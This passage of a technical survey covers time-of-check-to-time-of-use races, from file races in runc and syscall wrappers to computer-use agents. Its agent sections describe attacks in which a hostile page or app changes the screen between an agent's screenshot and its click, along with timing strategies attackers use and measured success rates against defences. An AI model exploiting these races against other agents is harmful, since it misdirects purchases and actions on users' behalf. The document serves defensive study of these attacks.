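A program can also hold a handle to the wrong object. In crun, a container program that is an alternative to runc, the first fix for the same mounting race opened the directory by name and mounted through the descriptor, but didn't check what had been opened. An attacker who made the swap before the open could still misdirect the mount until a later change added the check.

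In runc, the fix for the mounting race reintroduced an older flaw. An earlier version had refused to continue if a container's /proc, the directory through which Linux exposes information about processes and the kernel, was a symbolic link. The new code followed the link first and then checked its target. The target was an ordinary directory, so the check passed, and runc mounted the sensitive files wherever the container's author had pointed the link. The attack didn't require winning a race, because the link was there from the start. The flaw persisted for 22 months, until version 1.1.5. In their tests, Naeem and Henry rated the same change as fixed for the race and vulnerable to the older flaw.

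An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a handle to a page element. If the model picks the wrong button, binding the click to that button only ensures that the click reaches it.

### When the object no longer exists

An operation through a handle can fail where the same operation by name would go through. For example, sending a signal through a pidfd returns an error if the process has ended, while sending it to the old process ID might reach a new process that has been given the same number. The error is safer because nothing has happened yet and the program can detect the problem, then look again, choose another target or ask the user. An operation that reaches the wrong object usually reports success, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

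Failing safely may still let an attacker prevent an operation they can't redirect. Naeem and Henry launched the repaired runc 50 times under a heavier attack, starting 19 containers in each launch. No container escaped, but in every launch runc refused to start at least one, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service.

The program must also stop when the failure occurs. runc keeps containers away from certain sensitive files by mounting /dev/null, an empty device, over them. In versions affected by a flaw published in 2025, an attacker could hide /dev/null just before the mount, and runc carried on without covering the file. In Naeem and Henry's tests, runc left uncovered a file that exposes the kernel's memory. The repaired version opens /dev/null beforehand, verifies that it is the real null device, and mounts it through the resulting descriptor. In all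 20 held tests of the repair, runc covered the file correctly even though the name /dev/null had disappeared.

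## Atomic check-and-use: testing and acting in one step

A handle ties an action to a particular object, but some conditions have no object for a handle to refer to. A program may need to create a file only if its name is still free, or an agent may need to buy a ticket only if it still costs $500. An atomic check-and-use tests such a condition and acts on it in one operation, so that no other party can intervene in between.

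An operation is atomic if other programs can't interfere with it or see its intermediate states while it runs, however long it takes. Attackers could exploit runc's window even though it lasted only 28 microseconds. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of Linux that could install a software package atomically. The installation took about 0.9 seconds, some 30,000 times as long as runc's window, but no other program could access the half-installed files.

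### Three file operations

If a program checks that a file name is free and then creates the file, another program can take the name in between. Calling open() with both O_CREAT, which creates a missing file, and O_EXCL, which makes the call fail if the name already exists, prevents this. A symbolic link counts as an existing name wherever it points, so an attacker can't redirect the new file by placing a link at that name first. The *open(3p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual gives the example of a program that creates a lock file this way before updating the password file. If the call fails, the program exits, on the assumption that someone else is making an update.

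The manual requires the test and the creation to be atomic "with respect to other threads" that make the same kind of call for the same name. It doesn't guarantee atomicity against a program that takes the name by other means, although a kernel may protect against that too. A lock file also restrains only the programs that check for it. Porter and colleagues point out that a careless administrator can still corrupt the account files by editing them directly.

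The call openat2(), part of Linux since version 5.6, applies a condition to a whole path lookup. The program passes a directory's descriptor, a path and limits on the lookup. Under RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call fails if any part of the path leads outside the directory. Under RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, it fails if any part is a symbolic link, whereas the older option O_NOFOLLOW covers only the last part. If the lookup stays within the limits, the same call returns a descriptor, which is the program's handle to the checked file. Dean and Hu's proof assumed that no call checked a user's permissions and returned a handle in one step. openat2() checks a different condition, the file's location.

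Other programs can still move directories during the lookup. If the path contains "..", which means "go up one directory", a move at the wrong moment can make that step lead outside the permitted directory. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the call returns an error if the kernel can't rule this out, and the program may try again. A kernel check can still have bugs. FreeBSD's earlier option for the same purpose had one that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

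A program can replace a file atomically by writing the new version under a temporary name, then calling rename() to give it the old file's name. Anyone who opens that name gets either the complete old file or the complete new one. But plain rename() doesn't check whether the old file has changed since the program read it. If two programs read the same settings file, each change one line and each rename their version into place, the later rename erases the earlier change. Arch Linux's copy of the manual describes an option, RENAME_NOREPLACE, that makes the call fail if the new name already exists. That doesn't help here, because the programs are replacing an existing file and need the call to fail only if that file has changed.

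### Compare-and-swap and version numbers

Compare-and-swap performs the missing test. The caller names a location x, the value e it expects to find there, and a new value n. In one step, the operation does the following:

- If x = e, it sets x to n and reports success.
- If x ≠ e, it leaves x alone and reports failure.

Most modern processors can check and update a small piece of memory in one step, using a single instruction or a short built-in sequence. Comparing values can miss a change if the value has since changed back, as when an attacker restores a file link before a second check. A version token avoids this problem if every change gives it a value never used before.

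Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, list several services that offer compare-and-swap to their clients. On the web it takes the form of the If-Match header, a line that a client adds to a request. Suppose that an airline's server supports it for ticket offers, and that the user's limit is $600:

1. The agent's software requests the offer. The server returns a price of $500 and the version tag "17".
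2. While the model is thinking, the price rises to $700 and the tag changes to "18".
3. The agent's software sends the purchase with the header If-Match: "17".
4. The server compares "17" with "18", refuses the request with the error "Precondition Failed", and sells nothing.
5. The agent's software requests the offer again and gets $700 and "18". The price is now above the limit, so the agent stops.

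The server also has to compare the version and record the sale in one step. A database can do this with a single statement that changes a row only if its version is still 17. If the server read the version, compared it in its own code and then wrote the sale, the price could change between the read and the write. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap, checking separately was no safer than not checking.

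An agent that clicks a purchase button normally can't control this header, because the page's code sends the request. The site would have to build the check into its purchase form.

### Locking during thought or validating at the end

A program that thinks for several seconds between reading and acting could lock the state when it reads it and release the lock after it has acted. Nobody else can change the state while it is locked, so the program's conclusion still holds when it acts, but everyone else has to wait. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a program that met a locked database row gave up after 250 milliseconds, far less time than an agent's model usually spends thinking. The owner of the state also has to agree to the lock, as an airline may when it reserves a fare for a customer, and a hostile website has no reason to agree.

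The alternative is to take no lock and validate at commit, when the action takes effect. The program keeps a version token, or some other condition, from when it read the state and submits it with the action. The owner of the state then tests the condition and acts in one atomic step. Database researchers call this optimistic concurrency control.

The two designs give different guarantees. Write s(t) for the state at time t, r for the time of reading and c for the time of commit. Locking ensures that

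s(t) = s(r) for every t from r to c.

Validation at commit lets the state change any number of times and ensures only that

the action takes effect at c only if P(s(c)) is true,

where P is the condition. The test of P and the action must form a single step, but the reading and the thinking before it need not be atomic and can take any amount of time.

An agent therefore doesn't need the screen to stay still while its model thinks. A click can still be safe after ten seconds of thought, provided that whatever delivers the click can test the condition as part of the delivery. Re-checking just before sending the click still leaves a short gap in which the screen can change, because the check and the click are separate steps.

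The agent's software must also take the version tag for the condition from the same state that it shows the model. If it fetched the tag again just before buying, it would send "18", and the server would accept the purchase at $700 even though the model had only seen $500.

Validation detects changes but doesn't prevent them, so the agent may have to start again. If changes that make P false arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and each attempt takes T seconds, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λT). The agent therefore needs e^(λT) attempts on average. The table uses Xu's mean gap of 6.51 seconds for T.

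| Average time between changes | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 80% | 1.2 | 8 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 27% | 3.7 | 24 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.15% | about 670 | over an hour |

A condition that covers every pixel would be nearly useless on a page with a running clock, but one that covers only the price might rarely fail.

### System-call wrappers: a checker around the operation

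The system-call wrapper is the closest precedent for a checker placed around an agent's click. A wrapper intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, inspects each one, and lets it through or blocks it. Research sandboxes and commercial antivirus products used wrappers because they required little or no change to the kernel's existing code. A screen checker similarly intercepts the click, compares the current screen with the screenshot, and passes the click on if they match.

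In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel describes what went wrong in building a sandbox called Janus. A small kernel module paused the sandboxed program at each sensitive call and asked a process outside the kernel for a decision. If that process approved, the kernel resumed the call and interpreted the request independently. In between, another process could change what the request meant, for instance by changing which file a path led to. Garfinkel shows that three successively stricter rules on symbolic links could each still be bypassed.

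Janus also kept its own record of the type of each network connection. This record could be wrong because the programmers had overlooked a call that changes which connection a number refers to. The mistake survived for several years even though other people had read the code. Garfinkel advised querying the kernel instead of duplicating its work. Similarly, a screen checker that works out for itself which element lies under a coordinate may get a different result from the hit test.

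Four years later, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson bypassed the protections of three wrapper systems. One of them, GSWTK, was vulnerable even though it ran entirely inside the kernel. Of the 23 GSWTK wrappers available for Unix, 16 had at least one vulnerability. In the races Watson concentrated on, the wrapper copied part of a request from the program's memory to check it, and the kernel later copied the same part again to use it. The program could change the contents between the two copies.

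Shortening the gap between check and use made no measurable difference to the attacks, and Watson reports a 100% success rate across the packages. The gap in GSWTK often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds on Watson's machine. In Systrace, which consults a process outside the kernel, it exceeded 100,000 cycles, or 31 microseconds. Some wrappers were safe because they checked only the type of call or the identity of the calling process. The wrapper and the kernel used the same stored value for these checks, so there was no second copy to change.

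The race could also make records inaccurate, because a wrapper might log one command while the kernel ran another. An agent's log of the screens it checked could mislead an investigator in the same way.

Janus dealt with changed arguments by copying them into kernel memory and making both the checker and the kernel use that copy. Watson notes that this kind of fix protects the text of a request but not what the text refers to. A click by position needs protection for what it refers to, because the button or window under its coordinates can change while the coordinates stay the same.

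Another proposal was to look for a violation after the call and then repair the damage. Watson doubted that this would work for calls with complex side effects, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection. In their tests, Naeem and Henry classify a program as vulnerable if it acts on the substituted object, even if it then detects the change and stops. An agent that notices the wrong price only after buying the ticket would also count as vulnerable.

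### Checking where the kernel uses the data

Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, put the check in a different place. They added hooks to the Linux kernel, points at which it calls a security module for a decision. Each hook sits just before the kernel accesses an object and after it has looked up the name. When a program creates a directory, for example, the kernel does the following:

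1. Lock the parent directory.
2. Run the kernel's ordinary permission tests.
3. Call the hook, and stop if the security module refuses.
4. Create the new directory.
5. Release the lock.

The kernel passes the module the parent directory it has already found, so neither has to look up the path again. The lock blocks competing changes to that directory until the kernel has finished. With a wrapper, the check would end before the kernel looked up the path and took the lock.

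Watson recommended this arrangement but warned that it provides the means to avoid races and doesn't eliminate them all. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson says more bluntly that wrappers "are a bad idea" unless someone is willing to redesign how the operating system receives requests.

These frameworks differ in how much they can lock during a check. FreeBSD's version confirms at each hook that the kernel holds the relevant locks. Another framework, kauth, lets a hook consult a process outside the kernel, but the kernel can't hold some of its locks during such a check. An agent's checker would face the same limit if it called a model at the last moment, because the answer could take seconds. The model's judgement has to be turned beforehand into a condition simple enough for the browser or operating system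 to test immediately.

### What the owner of the state has to provide

A program can't build an atomic operation out of separate checks and actions. The kernel has to provide it for files, and the airline's server for tickets. Even within one kernel, support varies by call. Naeem and Henry note that openat2() can limit a path lookup but mount() has no such options. Porter and colleagues counted more than a dozen calls that Solaris and Linux developers had added over seven years to deal with file races, and argued that programmers shouldn't have to lobby for a new call each time.

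An atomic operation also covers only the state that its provider controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a database can test and change one row in a single statement, but a condition that depends on other rows or an outside service requires coordination with everyone who can change those. The airline's server can test the ticket price as it makes the sale, but it can't ensure in the same step that the meeting the user is flying to is still in the calendar.

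### Operating-system transactions

Porter and Witchel point out in *Operating Systems Should Provide Transactions* that some critical operations don't fit into a single system call. The general solution is a transaction: the program marks a beginning and an end, and all the calls between them take effect together or not at all. In the printing program, access() and open() would go inside one transaction, so an attacker's change to the file name would come either before both calls or after both.

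Porter and colleagues built this into TxOS, their experimental version of Linux, and tested it with the attack program that Borisov and colleagues had used to defeat repeated checks. On TxOS, the victim program opened the correct file, and the kernel suspended the attacker's program when it tried to make a conflicting change. The victim program ran no measurably slower than the unprotected version did on Linux.

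If two transactions conflict, TxOS undoes one and starts it again. Even programs that don't use transactions run slightly slower on TxOS; compiling the Linux kernel took about 2% longer. Installing software inside a transaction took 10% to 70% longer than on ordinary Linux. Common file calls took 6.6 times as long on average when each was wrapped in its own transaction.

A transaction also can't wait for a reply from outside. TxOS holds outgoing messages until the transaction ends, so a program that waits for a reply before ending the transaction will wait forever. For one installation test, Porter and colleagues had to remove a step that signalled a running service and waited for it to exit. An agent that put its screenshot, model call and click in one transaction would have the same problem if the model ran on another machine. The model call would have to happen outside the transaction,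 which would contain only the final test and the click.

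## Re-checking the screen or page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers don't let an outside program check a page and click on it in one step, and they propose adding a way to do so. In published defences for computer-use agents, the agent's software therefore checks the screen or page again just before sending the click as a separate step. Xu built such a check for the desktop, and Jiang and colleagues built one for the browser.

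### Comparing the screen with the screenshot

Xu's defence is a 180-line Python module that wraps the function for sending clicks. It needs no change to the model or its instructions. Once the model has chosen where to click, the module takes a fresh screenshot, compares it with the one the model saw, and goes through three layers:

1. **The area around the click.** The module cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels, centred on the click position, out of both screenshots. It then computes their structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images. If the result is below 0.92, it aborts the click.
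2. **The rest of the screen.** It counts the pixels outside the square whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. If these make up more than 0.2% of the total, it aborts.
3. **New windows.** It compares the lists of open windows from the two moments and aborts if a new window's title contains one of a few words, such as "security" or "warning".

If every layer of the check passes, the module sends the click. The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds, and the screenshot accounts for about half of that. Xu decided against using a model to compare the screens because that would take about five seconds and leave a new gap before the click almost as long as the old one.

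With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, Xu ran 45 trials of each of five kinds of change without the defence, and 45 more with it.

| Change after the screenshot | Clicks redirected without the defence | Clicks aborted with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner of the screen | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Dialog in the middle of the screen | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Overlay covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
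| Window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Invisible change to the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The first four rows make up the 180 trials in which the defence intercepted every visible attack. But the banner and the dialog had not redirected any clicks even without the defence. The banner was too far from the target, and the dialog usually led the agent to report that it couldn't continue. Going by the undefended rates, only about 75 of the 180 aborts prevented a misdirected click.

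The layer that compared the area around the click position caught all 45 raised windows and 30 of the 45 full-screen overlays, and the count of changed pixels caught everything else. The window list never detected the raised window. The raised window lowered the similarity to 0.54 on average, but across models and tasks it reached as high as 0.89, just under the limit of 0.92.

In the last row, the change altered what the click did without altering how the page looked, and none of the layers could detect this. One trial aborted because of an unrelated animation in the browser, and the attack succeeded in the other 44. Xu suggests adding a layer that compares the structure of the page.

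The trials do not test the residual window, the time between the second check and the click's arrival. Every change came one second after the first screenshot. In the raised-window trials without the defence, the agent took about four seconds to act, so at that pace the raised window would have been on the screen for about three seconds before a second check. The results therefore show that the check detects a visible change that is already there, but not how often an attacker could make the change just after the check. Xu does not measure the residual window, though it is probably no more than about a tenth of a second, given how quickly the check runs.

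The results were similar with two other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, apart from one miss. In that trial Qwen took 35.2 seconds to act, and the full-screen overlay had closed itself after 30 seconds. The miss was probably harmless, because a closed overlay can't receive a click, but it shows that comparing two screenshots can't detect a change that reverses before the second one.

### Recording changes inside the page

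The defence by Jiang and colleagues keeps a record of changes instead of comparing two moments. It uses two facilities that browsers already offer to scripts. MutationObserver reports when a page's elements, text or attributes change, and ResizeObserver reports when an element changes size. The defence works as follows:

1. When the agent captures the page, the software attaches both observers.
2. While the model plans its next action, the observers record changes.
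3. Just before dispatch, the software looks at the records. If there are none, it carries out the action.
4. If there is even one, it aborts the action and alerts the user.

MutationObserver records a change even if the page later reverses it. To limit needless alerts about changes like a new background colour, the team set it to watch only attributes that affect what an element is or does, such as its link address, whether it is disabled, and its accessibility label.

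Jiang and colleagues added the defence to a sample agent published by OpenAI and tested it on nine constructed pages and five live websites. They ran each of these 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the defence, all 14 cases failed, even when the agent's instructions included a warning. With the defence, none failed, and each round of planning and acting took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

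The fall from 100% to 0% is impressive, but 140 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% per run. They can't rule out a small risk from the time that remains between the check and the click.

Second, an aborted action counts as a success, so an agent that never acted would also have scored 0%. Two of the live cases involve looking up Apple's current share price on Yahoo Finance and the price of Bitcoin on CoinMarketCap. Both pages update every few seconds, while planning took around ten seconds. A rule that stops the agent on any change should therefore stop it nearly every time, which prevents it from reporting an old price but also from reporting any price at all. Jiang and colleagues do not give the share of tasks that the protected agent completed.

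### How likely a change is to land in the residual window

In the browser defence, the residual window lasts about 0.13 seconds. The software reads the records with one command and sends the click with another, and the page can change in between. The browser also delivers the records with a slight delay, so the final check may miss a change made just before it.

Jiang and colleagues estimate the remaining risk with a simple model. Let R be the time from the observation to the final check, and assume that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. Let w be the length of the residual window. A hostile website schedules one change at time t. The change escapes the check but still comes before the click if

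R ≤ t ≤ R + w, which is the same as t − w ≤ R ≤ t.

The check therefore has to fall within a particular stretch of length w. Since R is spread evenly over b − a seconds, the chance of this is at most

w / (b − a).

The attacker reaches this maximum with any t between a + w and b. If w is at least b − a, the attacker can succeed every time by choosing t well.

The team estimated planning times of 10 to 15 seconds for their agent. With w = 0.13 and b − a = 5, the bound is 2.6% per attempt. They then made 1,000 attempts with the change at 13 seconds and another 1,000 with it at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. The model predicts about 26 successes in each series. Two attempts succeeded with the fixed timing and three with the random timing.

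A tenfold difference is far too large to be chance. Uneven planning times could explain the result for the fixed timing, if few checks fell just before 13 seconds, but not the result for the random timing. When the attacker picks a moment uniformly at random from a five-second range, the 0.13 seconds after the check make up 2.6% of that range almost wherever the check falls. Either many checks fell outside the range, or a change had to arrive within a period much shorter than 0.13 seconds to have an effect. Three successes in 1,000 would correspond to a period of about 0.015 seconds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that planning times have no strict limits and that the window varies in length, but they did not test which of these matters.

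The measured rates of 0.2% and 0.3% are therefore encouraging for this agent, but they are unexplained, so it would be risky to assume them for other systems. The bound is a safer guide there, and it depends on how much the planning time varies, not on how long planning takes. Jiang and colleagues calculate that their defence makes the vulnerable period about 77 times shorter, cutting it from 10 seconds to 0.13. But an agent that always took exactly 60 seconds to plan would be easier to hit than one that took between 5 and 10.

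| Spread of planning times | Highest chance per attempt with a 0.13-second window |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.3% |
| 5 seconds | 2.6% |
| 2 seconds | 6.5% |
| 1 second | 13% |
| 0.13 seconds or less | 100% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't predict the window, because planning time varies with hardware and network delays and the website can't observe it. Other measurements suggest that some agents have more regular timing than theirs. In Xu's 45 runs on a checkout page, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.52 seconds. If the times were evenly spread, they would span about 1.8 seconds, and a 0.13-second window would give a bound of about 7%.

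Qian and colleagues found that the gap stayed stable across tasks for a given phone agent. One agent averaged 5.50, 5.58 and 5.58 seconds on three tasks. They conclude that an attacker could measure an agent's timing in advance. However, these figures are averages, so they don't show how much the gap varied between runs.

The comparison with file races is partly encouraging. Naeem and Henry's attack on runc often hit a window thousands of times shorter than this one, because it could keep swapping the directory. A website can't keep changing the page in the same way, because the observers record every change during planning and any recorded change stops the click, so the site effectively has one guess per click.

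Over many clicks, though, a small chance adds up. If an attacker makes an independent attempt on each of 100 clicks and succeeds with probability 0.2% each time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

At 0.3% it is about 26%, and at the bound of 2.6% it is about 93%. Extra clicks help the attacker, who needs to win only once, unlike the extra races in Dean and Hu's scheme for files, which helped the defender.

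Such a campaign would be easy to notice. In the model, a change at 13 seconds comes before the check, and so sets off an alert, 40% of the time, so 100 attempts would produce about 40 alerts. Whether the alerts protect the user depends on the response to them. If the agent just looks again and carries on, the attacker can try again after each alert.

### Changes that the check can't detect

A second check can fail because the change happens after it or because it cannot detect the change. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate these cases by recording when an agent can no longer alter its action and when the application receives it. They describe two runs in which an agent tried to click a notification before it disappeared. In both, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed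 to the click, so faster delivery might have helped. In the other, it disappeared before that point, but the latest image available to the agent still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent image.

Binding directly addresses only changes that come after the check. Even an atomic operation tests only the conditions specified for it. An atomic comparison of every pixel on the screen would not have detected Xu's invisible page change, because no pixel had changed.

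Each published check has a blind spot that follows from what it examines.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working, open-source interface for desktop agents. Before each click by position, the interface compares the current arrangement of windows with the arrangement at the last screenshot, checking which windows are visible, their stacking order, which one is active, and which lie at the target point. If anything differs, it sends no input, cancels the remaining actions in the batch, and returns a fresh screenshot so the model can choose again. Cancelling the batch is useful when an agent plans several clicks from one image and an early click opens a dialog over the position of a later one.

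In one recorded case, the software rejected a batch in the word processor Writer. The model corrected its coordinates from the new screenshot, and the software then carried out seven actions. But the check does not examine a window's contents, so an advertisement that loads over a link in the browser would not trigger it. Wang and colleagues designed the check mainly to keep an agent from relying on outdated screenshots as it switches between ways of controlling the computer. Their evaluation measures task success and cost, not resistance to attack.

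*Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, describes an even narrower check. The system numbers its snapshots of a page and rejects an action if it has recorded a newer snapshot than the one the action was based on. In one test, an outside program changed the selection on the page from A to B, but the system took no new snapshot. The old snapshot was still the latest on record, so the check accepted the action, which then applied to B. The check worked correctly, but it compared the agent's snapshot with the system's records, not with the page.

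| Defence | What it examines | What it can miss before the click |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Pixels and new windows | Page changes with no visible effect |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changes to the page's elements, text and layout | Other applications' windows, and embedded frames from other websites |
| Wang and colleagues | Arrangement of windows | Changes inside a window |
| *Nexus* | Number of the latest snapshot | Any change since that snapshot |

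Combining the checks could close some of these gaps. A record of page changes might have caught Xu's invisible change, and comparing screenshots would catch a window raised over the browser. The combined checks would still miss anything that neither the screen nor the page reflects, such as a price that has gone up on the airline's server but not yet in the browser. They would also leave the residual window between check and click, and might lengthen it if the software ran them one after another.

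### False alarms on busy pages

The more a check examines, the more harmless changes will set it off. Xu's defence caused no aborts in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. In the trials with the invisible page change, the check could not detect the attack, so any abort was accidental. Each of the three models had one such abort in its 45 trials. If that rate of about 2% per click were typical, a task with 20 clicks would have roughly a 36% chance of at least one needless stop.

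That was on a simple checkout page, and Xu set the limits on a clean Ubuntu desktop where ordinary activity changed less than 0.05% of the pixels per second. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels, roughly a 64 by 64 square. A video, a rotating carousel or an ordinary notification would easily exceed it. The banner in Xu's test changed 1.1% of the screen and triggered an abort every time, though it was nowhere near the click. Xu recommends setting new limits for each desktop environment, which takes about 30 trials, but a higher limit would also let larger malicious changes through.

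The rule that any recorded change stops the action is even stricter. Jiang and colleagues expect refreshing advertisements and other moving parts of a page to cause unnecessary pauses, but they do not report how often this happened. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) lists common page changes that an agent does not cause: a cookie banner appears after a delay, a server response rewrites part of the page, a third-party script shifts the layout, or a session expires and the site redirects the browser. Some of these changes should stop a click, but many leave the intended button unchanged.

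In Su and colleagues' recordings of OSWorld tasks, a check that stopped the agent at every noticeable change would have interrupted roughly one step in six, almost always unnecessarily.

An unnecessary stop delays the click, and if the agent starts its reasoning over, the screen has several more seconds to change. Chen and Wang measured this effect on simple tasks such as clicking a moving balloon. They compared keeping the original action, restarting the model on a new screenshot, and updating only the click position or the typed text. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

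| What changed | Kept the action | Restarted the model | Updated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it every time. But the software restarted the model because the balloon had moved six pixels, and the new click always missed because the balloon had drifted out of reach by the time it arrived. Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then settled, such as when an advertisement loaded late or a single dialog appeared.

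Updating the action took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, while restarting added up to 6.1 seconds. However, Chen and Wang wrote each update method for its particular task. Updating also works only while the agent's intended action stays the same. In another of their tasks, a trading signal switched from "buy" to "sell", and no correction to the click position could fix that. Similarly, if a ticket's price has risen above the user's limit, the agent has to decide again whether to buy.

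Jiang and colleagues alert the user and leave the decision to them. That is reasonable if alerts are rare, but on a news site with constantly changing advertisements, the user may soon start approving the alerts without looking. A hostile website can also exploit a strict check by changing something every few seconds, so that the agent never acts.

### Checking whether the target is right

A check can also test whether the thing under the click is acceptable, regardless of whether it has changed. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Visual Confused Deputy*. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. In the visual version, the click is meant for one element but the coordinates belong to another. Liu and colleagues give three possible causes: the model gets the position wrong, someone has altered the screenshot on its way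 to the model, or the screen changes before the click.

Their defence runs outside the agent and checks every click. It compares the part of the screenshot around the click position with example images of permitted and restricted buttons, and the agent's written reasoning with example descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. If either comparison points to danger, it blocks the click. This takes about 14 milliseconds.

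Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 screenshots from professional software. The best version of the defence blocked 87% of the wrong clicks and allowed 89% of the correct ones. In a smaller test of 13 scenarios, it blocked all seven harmful actions but also two of the six safe ones, a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had asked for. A harmful "Send" button looks the same as a harmless one, so the image comparison can't tell them apart. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons like this, the image comparison caught none of the dangerous actions, while the comparison of the agent's reasoning caught all of them.

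That second comparison is of little use in a race, because the model's reasoning about a harmless screen gives no sign of danger. The image comparison could help, but only if it used an image taken after the change. Liu and colleagues claim that their defence covers misjudged positions and some altered screenshots, but do not claim it covers changes before the click. Xu makes the same distinction, noting that their method tests whether the target was right at the time of observation.

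The approaches therefore catch different mistakes. If the model picks the wrong button and the screen hasn't changed, the checks by Xu and by Jiang and colleagues let the click through, but the defence by Liu and colleagues may block it. If the ticket price rises beside the same purchase button, the record of page changes stops the click, but Liu and colleagues' defence may not, because the button looks as acceptable as before.

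## Aiming an action at an element instead of a screen position

Re-verification only determines whether the agent sends its click to a screen position. With an element-bound action, the agent's software instead names a particular button, so the press should still reach that button if an advertisement has pushed it down the page in the meantime.

A reference to an element keeps pointing to that element wherever the page moves it, so it is more like a file descriptor, while a screen position is like a path name.

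The Bind function that Jiang and colleagues use covers two things that are worth separating here. Write E(a, s) for the element that receives action a in state s, and V(a, s) for the values the agent relied on, such as a price. With a coordinate click, both can change between check and use. An element-bound action that works as intended ensures that

E(a, s_u) = E(a, s_c),

or, if the element no longer exists, that the action fails. It places no limit on V(a, s_u).

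An element reference differs from a file descriptor in three ways. Many tools that accept an element reference convert it back into a position before they click, whereas the kernel reads or writes a file directly through the descriptor. A page can also delete a button at any time, while the kernel keeps an open file until the last program closes it. Finally, the page's scripts determine what pressing a button does, and the site can change them while the button stays where it is, but reading from a descriptor always means reading.

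### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues compared ten open-source agents on the same 14 cases they used to test their defence. The layout changed in five cases: a subscription pop-up covered a button, an advertisement that loaded late took an item's place, and three carousels, including those on the eBay and Amazon home pages, moved on to another promotion. The data changed in seven cases, and a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expired in the other two.

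The table shows how many cases of each kind misled each agent.

| Agents | How they click | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | By element | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Midscene | By position | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| computer-use-demo, openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S | By position | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Midscene has its own row because it reads the structure of the page, like the three agents above it, but did no better than the agents that see only screenshots. WebVoyager, Browser-Use and Midscene all combine page structure with screenshots, but of the three, only Midscene clicks by position, and only Midscene failed the layout cases. The group is small and the agents differ in other ways, but clicking by position is a convincing explanation for the failures, because identifying the right element doesn't help if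 the click goes to where that element used to be.

Jiang and colleagues recorded whether the change misled the agent, so a zero in the layout column does not show that the agent finished the task. They note that an element-bound action typically failed when the intended element had disappeared. An agent that got an error and gave up would therefore have scored as well as one that found the article and summarised it.

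In the data cases, a reference to the right element could not have helped. One page simulates an auction in which each press of a button raises the bid by $25. The user's limit is $600, but the current bid rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is thinking. The agent presses the right button and bids too much. In two other data cases, the agent fails without clicking anything, by reporting an old price for Apple shares in one and for Bitcoin in the other. In a shared Google spreadsheet, the agent types into the right cell, but its entry conflicts with what someone else has just put there.

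If a code expires before the agent submits it, the site rejects it and issues a new one. An agent that always takes longer to respond than a code lasts can repeat this forever. Only a faster agent or a longer-lived code would solve the problem.

### Choosing an element but tapping a position

In the Android study by Qian and colleagues, two agents, Droidrun and AppAgent, choose a component (Android's term for a part of the interface) but then calculate its centre and tap there, so the tap is still aimed at a screen position. The study's introduction to phone agents lists both as examples of agents that target a component instead of a coordinate, but its later comparison of the agents' designs shows that they tap coordinates. A third agent, mobile-use, lets the model choose between a coordinate and a component, and the other three always use coordinates.

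Choosing a component first did not stop the malicious app from redirecting Droidrun's and AppAgent's single taps. AppAgent withstood five of the seven multi-step attacks, but for an unrelated reason. It couldn't find one of the items to tap in the list of components it reads.

Droidrun took 10.95 to 11.98 seconds on average, depending on the task, between observing the screen and acting. If it had looked up its chosen component again just before tapping, the lookup should have failed, because another app filled the screen by then. The attack always worked, which suggests that the coordinates came from the earlier screen.

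A handle therefore has to survive until delivery. Once the software has converted an element into a position, the action is an ordinary coordinate click, whatever the model chose. If the conversion happens at time t_p and the click takes effect at t_u, a change of layout can redirect the click for a period of

t_u − t_p.

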